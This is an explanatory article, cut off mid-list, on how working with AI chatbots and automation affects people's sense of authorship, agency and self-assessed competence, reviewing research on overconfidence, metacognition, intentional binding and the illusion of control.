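# How AI assistance distorts users' sense of authorship and of their own competence

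## Authorship, ownership and competence: what can be misjudged

People who write, reason or program with an AI system form beliefs about which ideas and sentences came from them, how good the result is, and how well they would have done alone. Psychologists studied such beliefs long before chatbots existed, in research on the sense of agency, memory for sources and overconfidence. Researchers in human-computer interaction now test these beliefs in users of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users can err in either direction, and may claim the AI's work as their own or credit the AI with an idea that was theirs.

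### Six judgments about one report

Suppose Maria, an analyst at a housing charity, has until Friday to write a ten-page report on rent arrears. She types an outline into a chatbot and asks it to draft each part. She rewrites the introduction, leaves most of the middle unchanged, and replaces one of the recommendations with her own. The chatbot also finds a mistake in her percentages. On Friday she puts her name on the cover and sends the report. Two weeks later her director asks whose idea the hardship fund was, and whether Maria could write something similar for a client who forbids AI.

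While she worked, Maria felt to some extent that she was steering the process. This is felt agency, or the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and, through it, an outcome. Researchers ask people about it directly or look for indirect signs such as intentional binding, in which people perceive a voluntary action and its outcome as closer together in time than they were. Maria may or may not feel that the finished report is hers. Psychologists call that feeling psychological ownership, and it doesn't depend on legal ownership or the byline. The name on the cover is her declared authorship. To answer the question about the hardship fund, she has to use source memory, which is the memory of where an idea or text came from, not just of having seen it before. When she judges how good the report is, she is estimating joint performance, or how well she does with the AI's help. The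 client's ban forces her to estimate her unaided ability as well.

These judgments do not all go wrong in the same sense. Source memory can be checked against a chat log, and the two estimates can be checked against a grade for the report and a grade for a report written alone. No such fact makes a feeling of ownership right or wrong, but a researcher can show that the feeling doesn't track what the person did or doesn't match what the person says in public. Declared authorship is an act, and if Maria leaves the chatbot off the cover, she has misjudged something only if she forgot its part, not if she wants the credit or thinks nobody credits software.

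A user can misjudge one aspect of AI-assisted work without misjudging another. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, found that people who had a language model write postcards for them did not consider themselves the authors but often refrained from naming the AI as author. People can do this without misremembering anything or overrating their own writing.

Sometimes the judgments do move together. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 people write a short argumentative essay with a chatbot beside the text editor. After each exchange the writers rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence that they could complete the task on their own, and at the end they rated how far they felt like the author and how far they had felt in control. Confidence fell by about 0.115 of a point per exchange on average. The 83 people who finished at least two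 points below their starting level felt less like authors than people whose confidence held steady, felt less in control, and took over more of the chatbot's wording. A smaller group of 33 lost confidence and then regained it. They too felt less like authors than the steady group, but the study found no significant difference in how much chatbot text the two groups had used. (With 33 people, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

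*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, suggests why errors about competence might be connected. Koch argues that AI improves people's output far more than their understanding, and that people then judge themselves by the output. Someone who produces a good report with AI could therefore overestimate their own competence. Writers in the essay study instead became less confident as they received polished text. We can't tell whether their self-assessments became more or less accurate, because nobody wrote an essay unaided. Those whose confidence dropped had started at an average of 6 out of 7, so some of them may have been overconfident at first.

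An invented example with numbers makes the separation plainer. A user answers 20 questions with a chatbot's help, gets 15 right, and believes the score is 15. Alone, on equally hard questions, the same user would get 9 right but believes the figure would be 13. Overestimation is the estimate minus the actual score, when the result is above zero:

- joint performance: 15 − 15 = 0
- unaided ability: 13 − 9 = 4

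The user's estimate of their score with AI is exact, but their estimate of their score alone is 4 points too high. As a result, they think the chatbot adds 2 points when it adds 6. Telling them their true score with AI wouldn't correct either error, because they already know it. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose someone knows they would score 9 alone, but thinks they scored 18 with AI when they scored 15. They credit the AI with 9 points when it added 6.

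### What "overconfident" can mean

Researchers often call all such errors overconfidence, which hides important differences. In the 2008 psychology paper *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy sorted earlier studies by what they had measured. Most measured overestimation, as just defined. Others measured overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high relative to other people, or overprecision, which is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. A student who is certain they scored between 4 and 6 but actually scored 8 is overprecise and has also underestimated their score.

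To compare the three in the same people, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy, some hard and some in between. The students spread probabilities over the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Overplacement was then

(own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score).

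The second bracket is there because people who think they beat others are sometimes right.

On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 correct answers but believing they had 1.50, yet they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they averaged 8.86 and guessed 8.64, but placed themselves 0.48 points too high. On both kinds of quiz, the same students erred in one direction about their own scores and in the other about how they compared. A finding that AI users think themselves better than their peers is therefore weak evidence of whether they overestimate their scores.

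Moore and Healy explain the reversal without any appeal to vanity. Before a quiz, a person expects some score *m*. Afterwards the person has an impression *y* of how it went, and knows that the impression is imperfect. A sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

The weight *w* on the starting expectation *m* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the person's impression of their score is vaguer. If *m* is 5, *w* is 0.2 and the impression is accurate, someone who gets one answer right on a hard quiz estimates 1.8, which is too high. Someone who gets nine right on an easy quiz estimates 8.2, which is too low. People know even less about how others did, so their guesses about others stay even closer to the starting expectation. On a hard quiz, this leads them to overestimate other people's scores.

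Overprecision did not reverse, and the students were too sure on quizzes of every difficulty. On average, they were 90.5 percent confident in the ranges they gave, but the true score fell inside those ranges 73.1 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that the theory does not explain this.

### Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

A person can also estimate their total score correctly without knowing which answers were wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate metacognitive bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. The simplest measure of sensitivity is average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls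 discrimination.

The three users below are invented. Each answers 20 questions, gets 15 right, and says after each question how likely their answer is to be correct. The sum of those probabilities is the score that the user's ratings imply.

| User | Average confidence, 15 right answers | Average confidence, 5 wrong answers | Implied score | Overestimation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
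| A | 90% | 30% | 15 | 0 | 60 points |
| B | 75% | 75% | 15 | 0 | 0 points |
| C | 100% | 80% | 19 | 4 | 20 points |

Users A and B have no average bias, but A would find more errors if each had time to recheck five answers. A would recheck the answers that felt shaky and find most of the errors. B's confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong, so B would do no better than choosing five at random and would catch one or two errors. User C overestimates by 4 but would still be better than B at finding the mistakes.

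Researchers cannot distinguish A from B by asking only at the end how many answers they got right, since both would say 15. Fleming and Lau criticize one-off self-ratings in general for this reason, and the criticism applies to a good deal of research on AI users. To separate bias from sensitivity, researchers need a confidence rating for every answer.

Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy shift when someone habitually rates everything high or low. Fleming and Lau prefer measures that remove this effect, such as the area under a curve that plots how often a person is confident when right against how often they are confident when wrong. An area of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

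Sensitivity also tends to rise when the task gets easier, which complicates research on AI assistance because the assistance changes how many answers are right. The usual correction is a ratio, meta-*d*′/*d*′. *d*′ measures how well the person tells the alternatives apart, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person judged their own answers ideally. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence. The ratio is based on a model of one observer weighing their own evidence, which fits less well when the answer came from a chatbot.

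### What would show that a user took credit for the AI's work

A researcher who suspects that people remember a chatbot's ideas as their own can start by asking them. The questionnaire in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) asks essay writers to estimate what percentage of their document the model generated, in steps of 20. An answer of 20 percent shows only what the writer believes. To establish that the belief is wrong, the researcher needs a record, made at the time, of what the writer and the model each did.

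Such a record is harder to make than it sounds. Park and colleagues logged every exchange, removed the parts of the chatbot's replies that only restated what the user had written, and compared the rest with the final essay by shared three-word sequences and by similarity of meaning. The word measure gives the share of the chatbot's text that reached the essay, not the share of the essay that the chatbot wrote. A writer who asks for five different drafts and pastes in one of them whole would get a low figure, even though the chatbot wrote almost all of the essay.

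The study must also record where users say particular ideas and sentences came from. A rating of felt ownership cannot replace this, because a person can feel like the author of a paragraph while knowing that the chatbot typed it. The essay study has a log and ratings of felt ownership, so it can show whether the two are related, but not that anyone misremembered where something came from.

Studies must also include a comparison with work done without AI. A participant who answers "that was mine" to everything seems to take undue credit when the text is AI-generated, but gets a perfect score on text they wrote alone. Researchers need both sets of answers to distinguish this habit from confusion about what the AI wrote. Memory of unaided work fades too, and without a comparison, researchers would attribute that ordinary forgetting to the AI.

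Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, ran an experiment with all of these parts. They asked 184 people to think up short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each solution. Participants did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, so each served as their own comparison. A week later they said where each idea and each sentence had come from. The researchers mixed in material that the participants had never seen, to detect anyone who claimed to recognise everything. The design can show both when people claim the AI's ideas as their own and when they credit the AI with ideas that were theirs. The record is a little coarse, because it shows whether someone did a step with the chatbot but not who thought of what during that step.

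Claims about competence need the same comparison, because people overestimate themselves even without AI. Moore and Healy's students did so on hard trivia. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* that people working without AI overestimated their performance on law-school admission problems, and that people using AI did so more. A gap between AI users' estimated and actual scores therefore doesn't by itself show that AI caused the overestimation. If users overestimate by 4 points and a similar group without AI overestimates by 3, only the 1-point difference might be due to AI.

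Subtracting one group's gap between estimated and actual scores from the other's can still mislead. AI help usually raises scores, which in effect makes the test easier, and on Moore and Healy's account an easier test reduces overestimation by itself. The AI could therefore affect self-assessment even if the two groups' gaps are equal. In studies of unaided ability, the comparison group's scores also stand in for what the AI users would have scored alone. That substitution is fair on average if the AI was assigned at random. But Maria would have to write a report without AI to find out how she would do for the client who forbids it.

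## How the sense of agency arises and how it is measured

When Maria presses a light switch and the room lights up, she feels that she did it. Psychologists have three main explanations for this feeling, and all three fit this example well. But they make different predictions when a machine supplies the result that someone wanted, as usually happens when a person works with a chatbot.

### Prediction, inference and weighted evidence

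The comparator model ties the sense of agency to the control of movement. Roselli, Navare and colleagues, in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, describe it as a sequence:

1. The person selects an action, and the brain sends motor commands to the muscles.
2. The brain also produces a copy of those commands, called the efference copy.
3. From the copy, it predicts what the person will see, hear and feel.
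4. It compares the prediction with what the senses deliver. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result.

If the predicted and actual results of a movement don't match, the action can feel odd or not fully one's own. Haggard (2005), in *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, argues that the sense of agency comes from the brain's predictive control of movement and not merely from working out afterwards what happened.

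The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley gave much more weight to inference. In their theory of apparent mental causation, people have no direct access to the causes of their actions and have to infer them. Someone infers that they caused an event if they had a thought just before it, the thought fits the event, and no other cause is visible. The inference can be wrong, because a thought can meet all three conditions without causing the event.

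The comparator model and Wegner and Wheatley's theory differ on whether a person can feel agency without acting. Suppose a hidden timer turns on the lights just as Maria presses a disconnected switch. Both theories predict that she will feel she lit the room. Now suppose she keeps still and only thinks that the room is too dark, and the timer turns on the lights. On the comparator model, she should feel no agency, because she issued no motor command and so had no prediction to match. On Wegner and Wheatley's theory, she might feel some, provided she doesn't know about the timer.

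Cue integration theory combines the two. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, present it as a way of reconciling them: the brain uses signals from the moving body as well as beliefs, intentions and context, and gives each a weight. In research on perception, the usual rule is to weight each source by its reliability. For two sources this gives

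estimate = (*r*₁ × *x*₁ + *r*₂ × *x*₂) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

*x*₁ is how strongly the movement signals indicate "I did that", from 0 to 1, *x*₂ is how strongly beliefs and context indicate it, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities. Suppose the movement signals give 0.2 and the beliefs give 0.9. If the movement signals are four times as reliable as the beliefs, the estimate is 0.34. If they are only a quarter as reliable, it is 0.76. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale of this kind for agency. Mariano and colleagues add that the weights depend on what is being explained. The unreflective feeling of acting relies mostly on bodily signals, while beliefs count for more when someone stops to judge whether they were the author of an event.

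Suppose Maria asks her chatbot why rent arrears rose, and it replies with exactly the argument she had in mind. According to the comparator model, she should feel agency over typing and sending the request, because the letters appeared as her motor system predicted. She should feel little agency over the reply, because no motor command specified its sentences. One could extend the model to include expectations about meaning, but it would then no longer explain agency by the control of movement.

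According to Wegner and Wheatley's theory, Maria's fitting thought just before the paragraph appeared favours a feeling of agency, but the chatbot is a visible rival cause. Her feeling of agency should therefore be weak in a chat window and stronger with an autocomplete tool that quietly finishes her sentences. According to cue integration theory, her sense of agency should depend mostly on her beliefs and the context, because her finger movements carry almost no information about who composed the paragraph. What she has heard about the tool and how the screen presents its suggestions should then affect how far she feels that she wrote the text.

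### Measuring agency with a clock

Researchers can measure the sense of agency directly by asking people how much control they had. Roselli and colleagues note that people may give the answer that makes them look good, and that in daily life they mostly act without reflecting on their control. Many researchers therefore prefer an indirect measure, usually intentional binding.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced intentional binding in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, which tested nine participants. Each watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds and pressed a key at a moment of their choosing. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and the hand kept moving until it stopped at a random time. Participants then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of 40 trials, when they heard the tone.

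People misplace single events on such a clock too. To allow for this, the researchers ran baseline blocks in which participants pressed the key and heard no tone, or heard the tone without pressing anything. They then calculated, for each event,

shift = average error with both events − average error with that event alone

On average, participants judged that the tone came 15 milliseconds later than it did when it played alone, and 31 milliseconds earlier than it did when it followed their key press. The key press therefore made the tone seem 46 milliseconds earlier than it seemed alone.

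The researchers also made the participant's hand twitch involuntarily by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. As a further control, they applied a pulse elsewhere on the head, which made a click but caused no movement. The tone again came 250 milliseconds after each event.

| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Perceived gap |
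|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

With only nine participants, the individual figures are rough, but the two events shifted differently across the three conditions, and that difference was statistically significant. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process that binds intentional actions to their effects. In a second experiment, with 12 students, the tone shifted by 97 milliseconds when it always came 250 milliseconds after the key press, by 35 when it always came after 450, and by only 11 when it always came after 650. Mixing the three delays at random reduced the shift to 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and eliminated it at the two longer ones.

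### The dispute over what binding measures

The participants in the first experiment knew when they were about to press the key but had no warning of the twitch, so the two movements differed in predictability as well as intention. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Intentional Binding* and cite work by Kirsch and colleagues, who controlled for predictability and found that voluntary and involuntary movements produced the same binding. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a critical review, offers another explanation for the lengthened gap after a twitch, attributing it to causal inference. A sudden twitch is an implausible cause of a tone, so people perceive the two as further apart.

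Marc Buehner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, made causal belief the centre of the explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time* describes the reasoning. People are more likely to think that one event caused another if the two are close in time. By the rules of probability the reverse must hold too:

if P(cause | close) > P(cause), then P(close | cause) > P(close)

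Someone who knows that two events are causally related should therefore expect them to be close together in time, and because time perception is uncertain, this expectation can pull the perceived times towards each other. This argument doesn't require an intention. Buehner asked people to predict when a light would flash. In one condition they triggered the flash by pressing a button, in another a separate machine pressed the button, and in a third a signal light came before the flash without causing it. People expected the flash earlier when a button press caused it, and it made no significant difference whether they or the machine pressed the button. But Buehner measured when people expected an event, while Haggard and colleagues measured when people thought an event had happened, so Buehner's result may not explain theirs.

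Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, came closer to the original question by having volunteers in virtual-reality headsets estimate the time between a button press and a tone. Sometimes the volunteers pressed a virtual button, and the virtual hand followed their real one. Sometimes they kept still and watched the virtual hand press the button, while a device on their finger gave them the same touch. In the remaining trials, the button went down by itself. Anil Seth, a co-author, reports in a NeuroBanter post of the same title (2019) that binding was equally strong whether the volunteers moved or only watched the hand move, and that both conditions differed from the one without a hand. In a follow-up, people did feel more agency when they moved, a difference that binding, which is supposed to measure agency, had not shown.

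Suzuki and colleagues explain binding as cue integration applied to time. In their account, the brain estimates when an event happened by averaging all the available evidence, including sight and touch, and giving more weight to more reliable sources. If it infers that two events have a common cause, it moves their estimated times closer together. On this view, a person's intention is at most one source of information among several.

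Gutzeit and colleagues questioned the experimental procedure. Many experiments compare a key press followed by an effect with two events that the participant only watches. The conditions differ in agency, but also in whether the participant moves, and movement alone can change how people perceive time.

In their first experiment, they deliberately left this confound in. Forty participants pressed a key, and a white symbol on the screen turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In the baseline condition, participants did nothing while a symbol appeared and then turned yellow. After each trial, they held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. The second experiment, with 40 new participants, had a different baseline. Participants again pressed a key, but the symbols had already been changing colour at random. The key press triggered one last change, which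 looked as if it would have happened anyway.

| Condition | Underestimate of the interval | Felt responsibility for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: key press | 149 ms | 74% |
| Experiment 1: watching only | 79 ms | 11% |
| Experiment 2: key press, white symbol | 131 ms | 79% |
| Experiment 2: key press, symbol already changing | 143 ms | 26% |

The typical binding effect appeared in the first experiment but not in the second, although participants in the second still felt far more responsible for one kind of change than for the other. Because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, Gutzeit and colleagues also compared how well the data fitted each possibility. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the size that earlier studies had reported. They planned this calculation only after seeing the result, which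 makes it somewhat weaker evidence. Participants also still felt 26 percent responsible in the baseline condition. Among the ten who gave the lowest ratings in that condition, averaging about 5 percent, binding still did not differ significantly, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The second experiment is also hard to reconcile with Buehner's account. Participants did not believe they had caused the random-looking changes, yet they shortened those intervals just as much. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the perceived time between any two events that seem to belong together, for instance because both are part of the same trial.

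### The defenders' reply

Those who still regard binding as a measure of agency can point out that Gutzeit and colleagues did not use a clock. Gutzeit and colleagues acknowledge this and list clock experiments that favour a role for intention. In one, by Desantis and colleagues, binding was stronger when people believed they had produced a tone than when they believed someone else had, although the other person always produced it. In another, by Lush and colleagues, binding was stronger for voluntary actions than for the same actions under a hypnotic suggestion that made them feel involuntary.

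The clock has its own weakness, because participants have to say where a fast-moving hand was and tend to place it where their attention is. Cao (2023), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgement*, tested this by flashing faint marks around the clock's rim and recording which ones people noticed. When a tone came without warning, people noticed few marks before it and many after it. When their own key press triggered the tone, their attention was on the rim before it sounded, and they reported an earlier time for the tone. In the first experiment the difference between the two conditions was 113 milliseconds. Cao then replaced the unannounced tone with one that followed a vibration on the finger, timed like the key press. The difference shrank to 24 milliseconds and was no longer significant, which means the vibration had nearly the same effect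 as the key press.

The most direct reply came from Wiesing and Zimmermann. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and didn't get the result of Suzuki and colleagues. In every version, people judged the interval to be shorter when they really pressed the button than when they watched the virtual hand press it:

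| | Real press | Watched hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Experiment 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Experiment 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude, contrary to an earlier study, that intention drives binding. They had expected to explain the discrepancy by people's tendency to guess near the middle of the range of intervals, but their data did not support that. They suspect instead that it arose because the original experiment tracked hand movements less precisely.

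Their results are good evidence that acting adds something to watching, but weaker evidence that what it adds is intention. When people press a button themselves, they also feel their arm move and know more exactly when the press will come than when they watch a hand press it. Seth concedes that the missing sensation of movement also limited the original design. Gutzeit and colleagues removed that difference by having people press a key in both conditions, and found no extra binding. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, found binding when they compared movements with external events, but attribute it to sensory integration and the prediction of timing.

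Defenders also have evidence from patients. The review *Sense of agency and its disturbances* covers 15 studies with 692 people. Binding was abnormally strong in schizophrenia, in which people can feel that someone else controls their actions, and weak in Tourette's disorder and functional movement disorders. In several conditions, patients whose binding was further from normal had worse symptoms. These results would be odd if binding had nothing to do with agency. But these disorders may also affect attention or the perception of time, either of which could change binding by itself. The findings for autism, anorexia and borderline personality disorder were inconsistent.

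Binding probably responds to several things that usually accompany agency, including movement, predictability and a causal link. A researcher who finds more binding in one condition than in another has to rule these out before concluding that people felt more agency. For example, Roselli and colleagues found binding when a device pressed a button automatically, and they interpret it as a sign of agency felt on another's behalf. Suzuki and colleagues would interpret the same result as ordinary causal binding.

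### Why binding and ratings disagree

Gutzeit and colleagues cite several studies that found no correlation between binding and direct ratings of control, although the two should correlate if they measure the same thing. The two measures can also give different results when averaged across participants. Mariano and colleagues had people switch on a virtual light bulb, either by pressing a button themselves or through a passive movement of the hand. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the virtual hands stayed still. In the second, with 35 others, they moved along with the real hands. Participants in both experiments reported more agency when they moved actively, but binding appeared only in the second, and only when the bulb lit up after 200 milliseconds, not after 400 or 600.

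Cue integration can explain this result: when the virtual hands stay still, the unreflective feeling of agency lacks the bodily evidence on which it relies, but participants still know that they pressed the button and say so. Mariano and colleagues likewise interpret their results as a split between an implicit and an explicit sense of agency. But this reading can accommodate almost any disagreement between the two measures. Researchers can count agreement as support for binding and still attribute any difference to a feeling that the ratings missed. A critic could conclude from the same results that binding depends on seeing a hand move and isn't a measure of agency. To choose between these readings, researchers would need independent evidence of the implicit feeling, which binding was supposed to provide.

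Self-reports and intentional binding also disagree during learning. According to *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, people who perform better generally report a stronger sense of agency, yet binding weakens as people learn a task. Someone who relied on binding alone would therefore conclude that a learner's control was shrinking when it was growing.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite evidence that binding measured with a clock doesn't correlate with binding measured by estimating intervals, so the two are unlikely to both correlate well with any third measure. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* looked at individuals instead of averages. In one dataset, 15 of 35 people showed a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome, and in another 11 of 20 did, although both groups showed the usual effect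 on average. Researchers can perhaps use such a measure to compare groups, but not to tell how much agency a particular person felt.

### From a key press to an hour of writing

Binding would be hard to use on somebody who writes an essay with a chatbot, even if it were a perfect measure of agency over a tone. The procedure needs an action and an outcome that each happen at a definite moment, and it needs dozens of repetitions because the shifts are small compared with the spread of people's guesses. An essay takes shape gradually as its author reads, hesitates, deletes a paragraph, asks for another version and keeps half of it, and the author doesn't repeat these steps in the same way dozens of times.

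Chatbots also respond too slowly and too irregularly for binding to be a suitable measure. In the experiment by Haggard and colleagues, binding had nearly vanished when the tone came 650 milliseconds after the key press, and it was weaker when the delay varied. Other laboratories have reported binding over intervals longer than a second. But a chatbot's reply may take three seconds one time and twenty the next, and it appears word by word, so there is no single moment to which a key press could be bound.

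Autocomplete comes closer to the laboratory task, since a writer presses a key to accept a suggestion and the words appear at once. A researcher could measure binding there, but the result would be about the key press and its immediate effect. Maria causes words to appear whether she types them or accepts a suggestion, and she can know this while feeling that a suggested sentence isn't hers. Gutzeit and colleagues' participants showed equal binding for changes they rated very differently, so equal binding for typed and suggested words would not show that Maria felt equally responsible for both.

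Researchers who study AI-assisted writing therefore mostly ask people how much they felt in control, as Park and colleagues did. Writers have to sum up an hour's work from memory, and those who want to seem independent can overstate their control. But the question is at least about the essay, and researchers can ask separately about the argument, the wording and the decision to stop.

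## Feeling in control when chance or a machine does part of the work

People sometimes feel in control of things they cannot influence. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this the illusion of control in a 1975 paper, and the term now covers any case where someone overestimates their influence on an outcome. Langer studied games of pure chance. The case of AI users is less clear-cut because they do part of the work themselves.

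### Lottery tickets

Langer suspected that people treat a game of chance like a game of skill when it has features of a skill game, such as choice, familiar materials or an opponent. To test the effect of choice, Langer ran a lottery among about 50 office workers, with $1 tickets and a prize of about $50. Each ticket was a card showing a football player. Half of the buyers picked their own card, and the seller handed the others a card. Before the draw, the seller told each buyer that someone else wanted a ticket and asked how much they would sell theirs for. Buyers who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

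In another lottery, which tested the effect of familiarity, some tickets had ordinary letters and others had unfamiliar symbols. Holders could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds, but they were more likely to keep it if it had letters or if they had chosen it themselves. In a third experiment, students bet up to 25 cents a round on who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents against an awkward, nervous opponent and 11 cents against a confident one.

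Prices and bets are indirect signs of felt control. A buyer who knows the odds exactly might still ask for $8.67 because it would hurt to see a ticket they had picked win for somebody else. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 people, that tested beliefs about the odds directly. Choosing rarely made people think a good outcome was more likely. When it did, it was because some participants already believed that the identical options differed. Someone who thinks 7 is a lucky number will choose ticket 7 and rate its chances highly, but might rate them just as highly if a stranger handed them the ticket.

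Langer's participants had no control, so their only possible mistake was to believe they had some. People with partial control can also underestimate it. Moore and Healy's reasoning about test scores suggests that people with only a vague impression of their influence will overestimate it when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot.

### Hits that players did not earn

In *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010) studied partial control with a computer game. Players used a mouse to move a box along a track, trying to touch falling X's and avoid falling O's. After each 15-second round, they marked on two sliders how much in control they had felt and how well they had done. In some rounds, a hidden setting that the researchers called "magic" counted an X as touched if the player came within 15 pixels of it. The X then vanished with a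 beep, just as after a real hit.

Players' control ratings generally rose and fell with their performance ratings, so a higher control rating after a magic round doesn't by itself show that someone missed the trick. The researchers therefore compared the two ratings. Rearranged slightly, their measure is

agency score = rise in rated control − rise in rated performance

A negative score means that, compared with normal rounds, players felt their results had improved more than their control had. A score of zero means they gave themselves full credit for the improvement.

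| Group | Hits, normal → magic | Rated performance | Rated control | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 college students | 81% → 93% | 73.1 → 85.6 | 79.5 → 84.4 | −7.7 |
| 23 older adults, average age 78 | 62% → 85% | 50.0 → 62.3 | 49.3 → 59.5 | −2.2 |
| 36 children, average age 9 | 59% → 72% | 69.9 → 77.7 | 71.2 → 78.4 | −0.6 |

The students noticed that something other than their own skill was helping, yet even their control ratings rose by about 5 points. The children's ratings of control and performance rose by almost the same amount, and their agency score did not differ significantly from zero. The older adults' score fell between those of the other two groups and differed from zero only on a lenient statistical test. The children and the older adults were both significantly less sensitive to the magic than the students.

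In the magic rounds, however, the box followed the mouse exactly as usual, and only the scoring changed, crediting players with hits they had not earned. A child who took "in control" to mean control of the box had no reason to report less control because of those hits. The researchers had checked that players understood both questions, but the results may still partly reflect what each group thought control meant.

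Other rounds made the game harder by having the box trail the mouse by a quarter or half a second, or jitter at random by an equivalent amount. The students' agency scores fell to −8.9 with the delay and −13.7 with the jitter. They apparently felt more in control when the interference followed a rule. Older adults and children noticed the loss of control but didn't distinguish between the delay and the jitter.

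### Help with a movement already under way

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had thirty people use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and kept changing width. Without telling them, a computer reduced their error by 33 or 66 percent in some trials and increased it by as much in others. In the full-automation trials, it ignored the joystick and kept the cursor exactly centred.

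When automation reduced error by 33 percent, people felt more in control than with no help, although the joystick determined less of what they saw. With a 66 percent reduction, their control ratings did not differ significantly from those without help. Under full automation, they felt less in control than without help, even though they rated their performance higher than at any other level. In a second experiment, which tested 30 other people with finer steps of automation, felt control began to decline only when automation exceeded 90 percent. People can therefore feel that much of a machine's contribution is their own, as long as the cursor still responds a little to their hand.

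People may feel more in control when a computer helps them, even if they know about the help. Ueda and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people used two keys to steer a dot towards a square. In one condition, the computer kept the dot from moving away from the square. People reported more control in that condition than when all their key presses counted. Participants in a later experiment reported the same increase after being told about the assistance.

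The evidence from assisted pointing is less favourable. In a study by Coyle, Moore and colleagues, *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), 24 people moved a mouse pointer to one of two targets while an algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. A beep sounded shortly after each hit, and participants estimated the delay. Shorter estimates meant stronger intentional binding.

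| Strength of the pull | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −17 ms |
| Mild | −16 ms |
| Medium | +10 ms |
| High | +5 ms |

Only the step from mild to medium help was significant. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a certain point without reducing the user's sense of agency. Participants' comments indicated that they noticed even the mild help, so noticing it was apparently not enough to reduce binding. But the difference across all four levels only just reached significance, and a stronger pull may have weakened binding simply by making it harder to predict when the pointer would reach the target.

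A machine can also finish an action before the person does, as autocomplete does with a sentence. Toma, Mattout and colleagues (2023), in *Humans progressively feel agency over events triggered before their actions*, had players race a computer to click on a target and set off an animation. An algorithm predicted the click from the player's movements and usually started the animation first, by 78 milliseconds on average. When it did, players still said they had clicked first 74 percent of the time. That share rose over the roughly 40-minute game, even after the researchers controlled for the algorithm's improving precision, which shortened the gap.

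This error is probably partly perceptual, since a gap of 78 milliseconds is hard to notice and players claimed fewer wins when the gap was longer. The players' claim is also partly right, because the algorithm relied on their movements, so the animation depended on what they did even though it started before they clicked.

### When the machine makes the decision

In all these tasks, people carried out a movement and the machine improved or completed it. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, looked at what happens when a machine takes over the choice as well. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in their path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The researchers automated these steps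 one at a time:

- The participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

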